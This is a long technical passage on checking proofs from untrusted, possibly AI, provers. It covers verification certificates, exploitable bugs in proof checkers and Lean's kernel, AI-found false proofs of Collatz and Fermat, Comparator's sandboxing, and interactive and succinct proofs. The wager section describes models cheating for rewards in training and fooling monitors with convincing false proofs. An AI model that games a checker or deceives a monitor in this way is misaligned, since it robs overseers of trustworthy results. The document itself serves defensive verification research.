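Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that even a carefully written solver can't be fully trusted. It may contain programming errors, and it usually calculates with rounded numbers, which can make a failed proof look successful. An attacker might exploit either weakness. Solvers are typically too complex to prove correct, but a certificate lets a much simpler program check each answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require certificates for every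 "holds" verdict in the competition.

### A certificate for the running example

Take the claim that the output of the two-unit network never exceeds 1, and split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂. Two of the constraints on the inputs are

x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0.

Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which is the claim. When x₁ ≤ x₂, the constraints x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 give x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 in the same way. The certificate consists of the split and, for each case, the multipliers 1 and 1.

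Larger networks need more constraints and less convenient multipliers, but the check stays the same. Within one case, the proof checker has a list of inequalities of the form aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ, where v contains all the variables and aᵢ·v is a weighted sum of them. To prove that another weighted sum c·v is at most t, the prover supplies one multiplier yᵢ for each inequality. The checker confirms three things:

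- Every yᵢ is at least 0, because a negative multiplier would reverse its inequality.
- The left-hand sides, multiplied by the yᵢ and added, equal c·v exactly.
- The right-hand sides, multiplied and added in the same way, total at most t.

For the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the left-hand sides add up to x₁ − x₂ and the right-hand sides to 1 + 0 = 1, so the checker accepts. If the prover claims a bound of 0.9, the checker rejects these multipliers because 1 is greater than 0.9. No other multipliers would work, since the permitted input (1, 0) produces 1.

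Solvers often record the same reasoning as a contradiction. By *Farkas' lemma*, a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some nonnegative multipliers make the left-hand sides cancel and the right-hand sides total less than 0. Adding the multiplied inequalities then gives 0 ≤ a negative number, which is impossible. To test whether the output can reach 1.01 where x₁ ≥ x₂, we add the inequality −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.01 to the two constraints above. With multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the left-hand sides cancel and the right-hand sides total −0.01, so no such input exists.

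Gokavarapu proves that these certificates are complete for linear reasoning. If a linear bound follows from a list of inequalities that has at least one solution, some multipliers prove it, and these can be rational if all the numbers in the inequalities are rational. He also proves that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however long the list is. A single case therefore has a fairly compact proof, but the number of cases can become unmanageable.

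A dishonest prover might leave out the case that contains the violation. The checker therefore has to confirm that, at every split in the tree of cases, one branch covers the inputs for which the unit is on and the other covers those for which it is off. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that when every split is covered this way, proving every branch proves the whole claim, because any counterexample would have to lie in one of the branches. The checker must also derive the inequalities itself, from the network and the specification, because a prover who supplied them could include a false one.

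Straight-line bounds fit into the same scheme. With the two lines from earlier written as inequalities, the multipliers 1 and 1 prove the running example without a split. But the lines are valid only if x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the certificate must also include a proof of that range.

### Why the checker needs exact fractions

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose the right-hand sides of a supposed contradiction add up to

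10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ − 0.5.

The true total is 0.5, so there is no contradiction. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so a checker that adds from left to right gets −0.5 and accepts a false proof. A dishonest prover can look for weights and multipliers that cause this error.

Exact fractions remove this opportunity. They can represent the network's weights exactly, since every floating-point weight is a fraction. The solver can still search with fast, rounded arithmetic and convert its multipliers to fractions at the end. If rounding has made the multipliers invalid, the checker rejects the certificate, and the solver has to repair it or leave a true claim unproved. Rounding in the solver can therefore make the method incomplete but not unsound. This result applies to the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network does its own rounding, which a later section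 addresses.

### What real certificates cost

Isac and colleagues worked with Marabou, a solver that can record a proof while it searches. Each case it closes adds one list of multipliers to the proof. Marabou also records *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds it derives along the way. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, even if the earlier bound on the input was 7. Each lemma needs its own list of multipliers. Marabou saves every lemma in case it is useful later, so most of a proof can consist of lemmas that nothing else depends on.

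The researchers remove unnecessary lemmas in two steps. When Marabou closes a case, their program checks which bounds the final sum used, traces them back to the lemmas they came from, and discards lemmas that no part of the proof uses. It then discards lemmas that were used but can be dropped without losing the contradiction. In their small example, the right-hand side of a contradiction is −2, and one lemma contributes −1 of that. Without the lemma the total is −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need it.

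The next table gives their average results for the version that also considers how many other lemmas each removal would make unnecessary. Sizes are counted in lists of multipliers, and checking times are in seconds.

| Networks | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
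| Image classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The proofs became 37% to 82% smaller. Discarding unused lemmas accounted for most of the reduction. Solving took up to 20% longer, although it became slightly faster for the wine classifier.

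For the image classifier, Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds to find a proof and 1,633 seconds to check it before minimisation. Even the smaller proofs are far too long for people to read. A collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLU units, which the paper's encoding turns into about 600 equations, and every list contains a multiplier for each equation. With 53,145 lists, that makes about 32 million numbers, although many may be zero.

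Memory was another obstacle. On 180 collision-avoidance problems, with five hours and 16 gigabytes for each, the original version solved 123 and ran out of memory on the other 57. Discarding unused lemmas raised the number solved to 151, and the remaining 29 timed out. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools that didn't have to supply proofs solved all 186 problems in a nearly identical set within about two minutes each. They ran on graphics processors and Marabou on a single ordinary processor, so proof production accounts for only part of the difference.

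On one of the 180 problems, Marabou either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check, depending on the version. The failed check revealed a problem that a user could not have seen from the verdict alone. The researchers suspect that Marabou's calculations were numerically unstable in this instance.

They measured checking times with Marabou's built-in checker. They plan to extend a separate, certified checker, written in the theorem prover Imandra, to handle the proofs of lemmas too. Until such a checker covers the whole proof, users still have to trust some code that has not been proved correct.

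### When a certificate is enough

If a complete certificate exists and the proof checker can read all of it, the bank doesn't need a challenger. One run of the checker is enough, with no random questions and no probability of error to estimate. It doesn't matter how the company found the multipliers, or whether an AI found them, because the sum of the inequalities doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. The bank still needs a sound checker and a specification that expresses what it wants.

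A certificate may be too long even for a computer to check. In the collision-avoidance tests, Marabou's checker processed about 6,500 lists of multipliers per second. A proof that had to split on 40 units in every combination would contain 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion, and would take more than five years to check at that speed. Better bounds often avoid most of the splits, but if NP and coNP differ, some true bounds have no short proof. The bank then needs a way to test a proof without reading all of it.

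Secrecy can also make a certificate hard to check. The checker needs the network's weights to write down the inequalities, and the company may consider those weights its most valuable secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which a later section covers, can certify a property without revealing the weights.

Most often, there is no certificate. The solver may time out, as it did on 5% of Kaulen's runs, or it may be unable to output a proof. Isac and colleagues tested the proof-producing version of Marabou on the four competition benchmarks where it scaled reasonably well. The largest network they describe has 1,750 hidden units. Their method doesn't yet cover the kind of bound propagation that the best 2026 solvers rely on, because the proof would have to justify every straight-line bound. For a property such as "the model never gives harmful medical advice", nobody can write down the inequalities,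 because deciding what counts as harmful takes human judgement.

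## Dishonest proofs and faulty proof checkers

A prover can get a false claim accepted by exploiting a single mistake in the proof checker. Lean and similar systems have a statement called False, which should have no proof and which implies every other statement. A prover who gets the checker to accept a proof of False can therefore also "prove" that any system is safe.

The checker for the previous section's linear certificates only has to add inequalities. Richer kinds of proof need more rules and more code, which gives a dishonest prover more places to look for a mistake.

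### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code lets a computer run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. The host computer derives a formula from the program and the host's safety rules. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rules. The stranger supplies a proof of the formula, and the host checks the proof before running the program. Because the host writes the formula, the stranger can't replace it with an easier one.

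A recent example comes from Linux, where users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, but only after a built-in analyser establishes that each one uses memory safely. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the analyser rejects. The program has 800 bytes of memory. It first writes u bytes, where u can be anything from 0 to 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after them, so the second write can't go past byte 800. But the analyser keeps separate ranges for the second write's starting point and its length, each from 0 to 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600. Bound propagation gave too loose a bound for the two-unit network for the same reason.

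Two projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, let the user supply a proof in such cases. The analyser produces the formula "u is between 0 and 800, and the second write ends after byte 800", and the user has to prove that no value of u satisfies it. A solver outside the core of the system can find this proof, which is 33 steps and 852 bytes long.

A checker inside the core then goes through the steps. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and a single bug in it can compromise the whole operating system. While writing a formal description of the checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Even the honest 33-step proof contains one unchecked step. Other bugs made the checker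 access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such bugs to forge a certificate for an unsafe program.

Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates but comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if nothing satisfies the formula. Then they wrote a C version and proved that it agrees with the function, makes no memory errors and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Without this bound on running time, an attacker could submit a certificate that keeps the checker busy indefinitely. Keel stores its rewriting rules in a table, so a developer who adds a rule only has to prove that the new rule is correct.

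On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted every certificate that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the older checker had rejected. It rejected the forged certificates and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. Users still have to trust the analyser that writes the formula, the C compiler, and the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic and of the operating system's functions. Since Lean checked the proof about Keel, they also have to trust Lean.

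### From source text to the kernel

Keel's certificates use 50 rules about fixed-size numbers and true-or-false values, but Lean and its older relative Rocq (formerly Coq) have to check proofs of almost any mathematical statement. Both follow the *small-kernel principle* (or de Bruijn criterion), which allows any amount of untrusted software to help find a proof, as long as the result is a complete proof in a simple language that a small program can check. A bug in the search software may prevent the user from finding a proof, but it can't make a false statement pass. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists the small trusted kernel among Lean's main features, along with the option to export proofs for other programs to check.

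In Lean's language, a statement is a *type* and a proof is a *term* of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the term really has the type in question. A proof reaches it in several stages:

1. The parser reads the source text.
2. The elaborator fills in everything the author left implicit. It runs *tactics*, which are small programs that construct parts of the proof, and it turns both the statement and the proof into terms.
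3. The kernel checks the terms and adds the theorem to the *environment*, the list of everything it has accepted so far.
4. Lean saves the environment in compiled files that other projects can import.

An untrusted author can interfere at each stage of checking a Lean proof. Lean lets authors extend the parser and the elaborator. This is convenient for mathematicians who want their own notation, but it also means a line beginning with "theorem" may not mean what it seems to. Elaboration can also run arbitrary code, including code that alters files on the reader's computer. An author can use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without having the kernel check it, and a malformed compiled file can corrupt the program that loads it.

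The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are crafted to deceive the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For honest work, the blue check marks in the editor are usually enough. A reader who wants more assurance can list the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals any gaps in earlier theorems. The next level of checking is lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again and so catches theorems that bypassed it. But lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the compiled files, and the author's code has already run by the time those files exist.

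### How Comparator checks a proof

In May 2025, Rute (2025) called for a checker that people could reasonably rely on in adversarial situations such as AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. He noted that it was hard to know how to check such code properly. Lean's *Comparator* now does this job. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, originally built it for a series of mathematics competitions between AI systems. It works as follows:

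1. The user writes the theorem in a *challenge* file, with a placeholder where the proof should be. The prover writes the same theorem in a *solution* file, with a proof.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with very limited permission to write files. Any malicious code in the solution runs there.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the statements and proofs as plain data. Comparator avoids loading the compiled files because an attacker could craft them to corrupt its memory.
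4. Comparator checks that the two statements are identical, along with every definition they depend on. A prover who has quietly redefined "safe" to mean something trivial fails at this point.
5. It rejects the proof if it uses any axiom that the user has not permitted. Users normally permit only Lean's three standard axioms.
6. It sends the whole solution through the kernel again from the beginning.

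The user must not compile the solution before this, because its code could then rewrite the challenge file.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the axiom check matters. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and taking the result as an axiom. With the help of GPT-5.6, the company found that a function for cutting up text returned an empty string according to its definition in Lean but a non-empty one when compiled. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks in the editor. The kernel was not at fault. The list of axioms showed an extra one for the compiled code, so Comparator would have rejected the proof. The Lean developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

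Comparator also lets the prover fill in a definition, but Lean's documentation warns that this is easy to abuse. Suppose the challenge asks for a proof that "the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when X is true" and leaves the prover to define X. The user wants X to be either "true" or "false", but the prover can instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Definitions filled in by the prover therefore always need a further check, possibly by a person.

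*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to decide whether AI systems have solved any of 68 open mathematical problems. Because the problems are open, there is no known answer to compare a submission with. The AI and Comparator run in separate isolated containers, and only the source text of the proof passes between them, so tampering with its own copy of Lean doesn't help the AI. Users still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator's own code, the kernel and Lean's logic. They also have to trust that the statement in the challenge file means what they think it means, which a later section discusses.

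### The faults of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

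skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean's users can define a data type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for instance, can be a node with a list of smaller trees. Because this type contains itself inside another type (the list), the kernel generates an auxiliary type for it. In doing so, it dropped parameters that the definition didn't use and never checked what the author had put there. The elaborator does check them, so the fault was reachable only by code that sends a definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda also checked them, but it had an unrelated bug and failed to verify a type name somewhere else. The false proof exploited both bugs at once.

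Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also worked against Comparator. The second bug, in Bailey's checker, had been fixed a week before the Lean report, so up-to-date copies no longer had it. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda.

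Several more faults emerged that summer. Patrick Hulin found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of those five bugs could let a false proof past Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel.

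Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three new ways to prove False that he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared on 21 August in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The table compares these three faults with the Collatz bug.

| Fault in Lean | Fix | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped some unused parameters (Collatz) | Check them | Did not share the fault, but an older version had a separate bug |
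| Tests of equality depended on earlier tests | Remember only the exact pairs tested | Rejected both known exploits |
| A test for "is this a proposition?" answered no when it couldn't tell | Reject the term instead | Accepted the false proof |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Stop the counter from wrapping around | Unaffected |

The equality fault came from a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two terms are equal by definition. The test never confirms a false equality, but it can miss a true one. It may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms that had passed the test, so after the first two tests it would also confirm that a equals c. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had run before it. A carefully built input could make the kernel generate a rule for a data type that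 contradicted the rule's own type. After Selsam's report, an OpenAI agent turned the fault into two different exploits.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (14 September 2026) points out that all three of these faults need deliberately constructed input. People who check only their own work would be very unlikely to encounter them. Years of honest use are therefore weak evidence that a kernel can withstand a dishonest prover. The same release made the kernel check the rules it generates for data types, which it had previously installed unchecked. The release also requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to wrong results.

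These problems aren't unique to Lean. People working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz affair, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. AI systems have made such faults easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Defenders benefit more if they find the faults first, and they can recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel. By then, however, someone may already have deployed a system relying on a false proof.

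### Independent and verified kernels

Users can set Comparator to run nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel, and a false proof then has to pass both. If each kernel missed one attack in a thousand, far more would get through both than the one in a million expected if the misses were independent. Programmers who implement the same rules can make the same mistake, as happened with the test for propositions, and they may also copy each other's code. Even when two kernels have completely different bugs, an attacker can look for one in each and combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did.

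A second kernel is still worth running. An up-to-date copy of nanoda was immune to three of the four faults in the table, and the attacker has to find another bug for each kernel the user adds. The bugs also have to be unpatched at the same time, so users need current versions of every checker they rely on.

A more ambitious defence is to prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean, with a proof that parts of it are correct. Work on this proof uncovered a soundness bug, but an attacker can still look for bugs in the parts that the proof does not cover. The Collatz bug, for example, also affected Lean4Lean, because its developers had carried over the official kernel's treatment of data types, and nested types were among the last parts they had left to formalise.

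A complete proof would also have limits. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a full soundness proof inside Lean needs an additional assumption. The proof would cover only the checker's source code, so it would have missed the overflowing counter, which was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for every Lean program. Keel's developers dealt with memory explicitly in their proof, which was feasible partly because their checker has so few rules. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified checker for a different and simpler logic.

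People can also inspect the proof after the kernel has accepted it. The file that Comparator exports contains only definitions, statements and proof terms, so an inspector can load it into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the attacker's code. In the Collatz case, writing the malformed definition back out as ordinary source text exposed it, because the elaborator reported an error. A program can try this on every definition in a proof. Another tool, lean-inductive-models by Joachim Breitner, checks data types by translating them into simpler ones, and it caught both exploits of the equality fault. Such tests are easy to add, but each catches only certain kinds of fault.

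### The 48-hour wager

In September 2026, two people who work with formal proofs bet $256 on whether these checks will be enough. One of them wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and experts take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have looked at the proof and discussed it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

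The pessimist argues that Lean either accepts or rejects each proof, so it is an attractive source of rewards for *reinforcement learning*, a way of training AI systems that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Models trained this way often find ways to cheat, and a model rewarded for a false proof would learn to produce more of them. If a company also uses a monitor to look for cheating, training could favour false proofs that look convincing. The pessimist isn't sure that OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by looking for them, since some may have turned up when a model cheated during training. Experience in computer security also makes the pessimist doubt that reviewers will catch every trick.

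The optimist, who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, agrees that more bugs will appear and that AI systems will exploit them. The disagreement is about whether an exploit will fool experts for two days. The optimist expects exploits to be brittle, so a definition that gets past the kernel will probably behave strangely when someone prints it, translates it or traces how Lean processed it. Code that tampers with Lean also needs certain unusual commands, which reviewers can search for. The Collatz disproof supports this view, because reviewers could see that it was a cheat. The optimist is less confident about subtle errors in the formal statement, and worries about small exploits hidden in very large proofs.

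The optimist has the better case for famous problems. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be sensational, so experts would examine any claimed disproof immediately and expect to find a mistake. A proof that a new version of some controller is safe would surprise nobody. It might run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and the controller could be in use long before 48 hours had passed. Even in mathematics, experts can't check everything. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, and Kang and Kim report that the company's catalogue of Lean proofs includes a major result on the Riemann zeta function with the review status "unchecked". If the optimist wins the bet, it will be good evidence about proofs that experts choose to examine, but most safety proofs will have to be checked by automatic means alone.

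## One prover answering random questions

Even a flawless proof checker has to read the whole proof, and some true safety claims may have no proof short enough to read. In an *interactive proof*, the referee asks the prover questions instead of reading a proof. The questions are chosen partly at random, and an honest prover can always answer them, while a liar almost never can.

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give a simple example with graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The referee secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the copy could have come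 from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover gets 20 such questions right with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

This trick depends on a special property of graphs. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, works for any claim about how many inputs satisfy a logical formula.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose three bits describe a robot arm. The bit x₁ is 1 when the arm is moving, x₂ is 1 when a person is within reach, and x₃ is 1 when the brake is on. An input is unsafe if the arm is moving, a person is within reach and the brake is off. The prover claims that no input is unsafe, which is false because (1, 1, 0) is unsafe. A referee could easily try all eight inputs, but the protocol also works for 100 bits, which have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

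The referee first turns the description of the unsafe inputs into a polynomial, writing "and" as multiplication and "not x" as 1 − x:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃).

The function g is 1 for an unsafe input and 0 for a safe one, so the sum of g over all eight inputs is the number of unsafe inputs. The true count is 1, but the liar claims it is 0.

The players calculate in the field with 101 elements, the numbers from 0 to 100, where results wrap around after 100, so 50 + 51 = 0. The field must have more elements than there are inputs, because otherwise the number of unsafe inputs could be a nonzero multiple of the field's size, which equals 0 in the field.

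In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ as a variable X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. Only x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 contributes, so the honest message is X. The referee checks that the message is a straight line, because x₁ never appears squared in g, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count. An honest prover who claims one unsafe input passes, since 0 + 1 = 1. The liar needs the values to add up to 0 and sends 50 + X, which gives 50 + 51 = 0.

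Next, the referee draws a random number from the field, say 7, and substitutes it for x₁. The liar's message has the value 57 at 7, so the liar now has to defend the claim that g, with x₁ = 7, adds up to 57 over the settings of x₂ and x₃. The true sum is 7. The players then do the same for x₂ and x₃.

| Round | Honest message | Liar's message | Check on the liar | Random number | Liar's next claim | True value |
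|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 50 + X | 50 + 51 = 0 | 7 | 57 | 7 |
| 2 | 7X | 57X | 0 + 57 = 57 | 3 | 70 | 21 |
| 3 | 21(1 − X) | 70(1 − X) | 70 + 0 = 70 | 10 | 77 | 13 |

The liar passes all three checks. But no variables remain, so the referee can calculate g(7, 3, 10) = 7 · 3 · (−9) = −189, which is 13 in this field. The liar claimed 77, so the liar loses.

A liar succeeds with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%, over the three rounds. As long as the current claim is false, the honest line fails the check, so the liar has to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the random number in each round hits the crossing point with probability at most 1/101. The message 50 + X is a poor lie because it differs from X by 50 everywhere and never crosses it. A better liar sends 0 in every round and wins if the first or second random number is 0 or the third is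 1, which happens 2.9% of the time. The liar must send each line before learning the next random number, because otherwise it could choose a line that crosses the honest one at that number.

A larger field makes the error negligible. If there are n variables, each raised to at most the power d, and the field has q elements, the error is at most nd/q. With 100 variables, powers up to 1,000 and a field of just over 2¹⁰⁰ elements, the error is below 10⁻²⁵.

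Random testing fails when violations are rare, as it did for the two-unit network. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem by encoding violations in a polynomial of low degree, which can't be zero at many points unless it is zero everywhere. Only one of the eight possible bit inputs is unsafe, but the polynomial g is nonzero at 97% of the points the referee can draw.

### IP = PSPACE

The class *IP* contains every yes-or-no problem that has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time referee. Adi Shamir built on sum-check to prove that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

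Statements in PSPACE can alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The protocol handles "for all x" by multiplying the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1. For "there exists x", it combines those two values, a and b, as a + b − ab, which is 1 if either value is 1. Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, which would soon make the prover's messages too long to read. Shamir's protocol therefore has extra rounds that replace x² with x. This doesn't change the polynomial's values when x is 0 or 1, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

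The theorem covers many properties of *closed-loop systems*, whose actions affect what they observe next, such as an autopilot steering a drone through wind. If the controller and the environment model together have n bits of state, a run can last nearly 2ⁿ steps before it reaches an unsafe state, so even a counterexample may be too long to write down. But searching for one needs little memory. The system can get from state s to state t within 2ᵏ steps exactly when it can get from s to some midpoint within half that many steps, and from there to t within the other half. A computer can try the midpoints one after another, reusing the same memory. Checking that no run ever becomes unsafe is therefore in PSPACE, if each step is easy to compute. So is deciding the earlier game in which an autopilot answers 100 gusts. The theorem therefore lets a referee check all such claims in polynomial time.

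However, the theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's work. With 100 bits, the prover's first message adds up 2⁹⁹ values of a polynomial, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion per second. The prover has to compute this sum even if a solver could have proved the claim in seconds with a clever argument. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original protocol for showing that a formula has no solution essentially requires the prover to compute the formula's entire truth table. The protocol stays sound, but its completeness is of little use if no honest prover can finish the computation.

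### Making the prover fast enough

*Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (Couillard et al., 2023) deals with this problem by using *binary decision diagrams*, flowcharts that test bits in a fixed order and merge identical parts. The diagram for the robot arm tests x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn, and only one path ends in "unsafe". Many formulas with enormous truth tables have small diagrams. Couillard and colleagues found that a solver building these diagrams already computes, as intermediate results, the polynomials that the referee will ask about, so the prover only has to keep them.

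iSMC, the tool by Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, applies this idea to *model checking*, which tests whether the runs of a modelled system have a given property. To find out whether the system can become unsafe, a model checker starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state that leads into the set in one step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The system is safe if the final set contains no starting state.

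The prover sends the referee a log of the operations it performed, without their results. One of the prover's claims is that the last two sets are equal. The referee turns each set into a polynomial in the same way as before and asks the prover for the values of both at a random point. If the sets differ by even one state, the values almost certainly differ. The referee can't compute these values itself, so it asks about the operations that produced the two sets, then about the operations before those, until it reaches single variables.

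Czerner and colleagues gave the prover 15 minutes per problem, and the referee never needed more than 3.6 seconds. Answering the questions took the prover between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving the problem. The probability of accepting a false result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, and running the protocol again lowers it further. The tradeoff is a slower solver, which took 5.84 times as long on average as NuSMV, an established model checker that provides no such evidence. Compared with a direct use of the 2023 protocol, the new tool halved the running time on average and used a sixteenth of the memory. The log can still become exponentially long in the worst case. The tool accepts only models written in true-or-false variables, so someone would have to translate a neural controller into that form first.

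Many other solvers justify their answers by *resolution*, a rule that derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". Suppose engineers give the robot arm an interlock that applies the brake whenever the arm moves with a person in reach. An unsafe state would then have to satisfy four conditions:

- x₁
- x₂
- not x₃
- not x₁, or not x₂, or x₃ (the interlock)

Resolving the interlock with x₁ leaves "not x₂ or x₃", and resolving that with x₂ leaves x₃. This contradicts "not x₃", so no state is unsafe. For larger formulas, such proofs can be exponentially longer than the formula.

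*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) covers proofs from the Davis–Putnam procedure, which eliminates variables one by one. For a formula with n variables, the prover's time grows with n² times the length of the proof, and the referee's time grows with n² plus the length of the formula. But modern solvers find much shorter proofs than Davis–Putnam does.

Czerner, Krauss and colleagues developed ResCertify, which handles resolution proofs of any kind. The prover encodes the proof in three polynomials. One gives the statement at each position in the proof, and the other two give the positions of the two earlier statements it follows from. The referee then asks random questions to check that the proof starts with the original formula and ends in a contradiction, that each step relies only on earlier ones, and that each statement follows from the two it relies on. Doubling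 the length of the proof adds only a fixed amount to the referee's work. Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 conditions. The referee was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the prover took about 150 times as long as a standard solver.

ResCertify works only if some of the answers can't depend on earlier questions. It therefore uses two provers that can't communicate during the questioning. But a referee can't confirm that two AI systems aren't communicating. The developers accept that such protocols can catch mistakes but are unsuitable where security matters, which rules out most uses against a dishonest prover.

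### Succinct arguments

Cryptography can prevent a single prover from changing its answers. A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. The prover computes a fingerprint for each entry of a long text, then for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. The prover *commits* to the whole text by sending this last fingerprint to the referee. To reveal one of a million entries later, it sends the entry and the 20 other fingerprints the referee needs to recompute the last one. If the prover has changed the entry, the result won't match the fingerprint it sent earlier.

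In 1992, Joe Kilian combined such a commitment with a way of rewriting any formal proof, at greater length, so that an error anywhere shows up with high probability when the referee reads a few random positions. The prover commits to the rewritten proof, the referee names a few random positions, and the prover reveals them. The referee's work grows with the length of the statement but hardly at all with the length of the proof.

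Cryptographers call this a *succinct argument*. They say "argument" instead of "proof" because a prover with enough computing power to defeat the hash function could cheat. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that succinct arguments are already widely used in practice. Many need no live referee, because the prover derives the random questions from a hash of its own messages and publishes the result as a file that anyone can check. A dishonest prover can then try millions of messages in private until the questions are favourable. An error of 3/101 would therefore be far too large, and designers have to make it astronomically small.

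With a succinct argument, the referee could quickly check a neural-network certificate that has a trillion cases. The prover would still have to work through every case and then do the extra cryptographic work.

### Proving a property of secret weights

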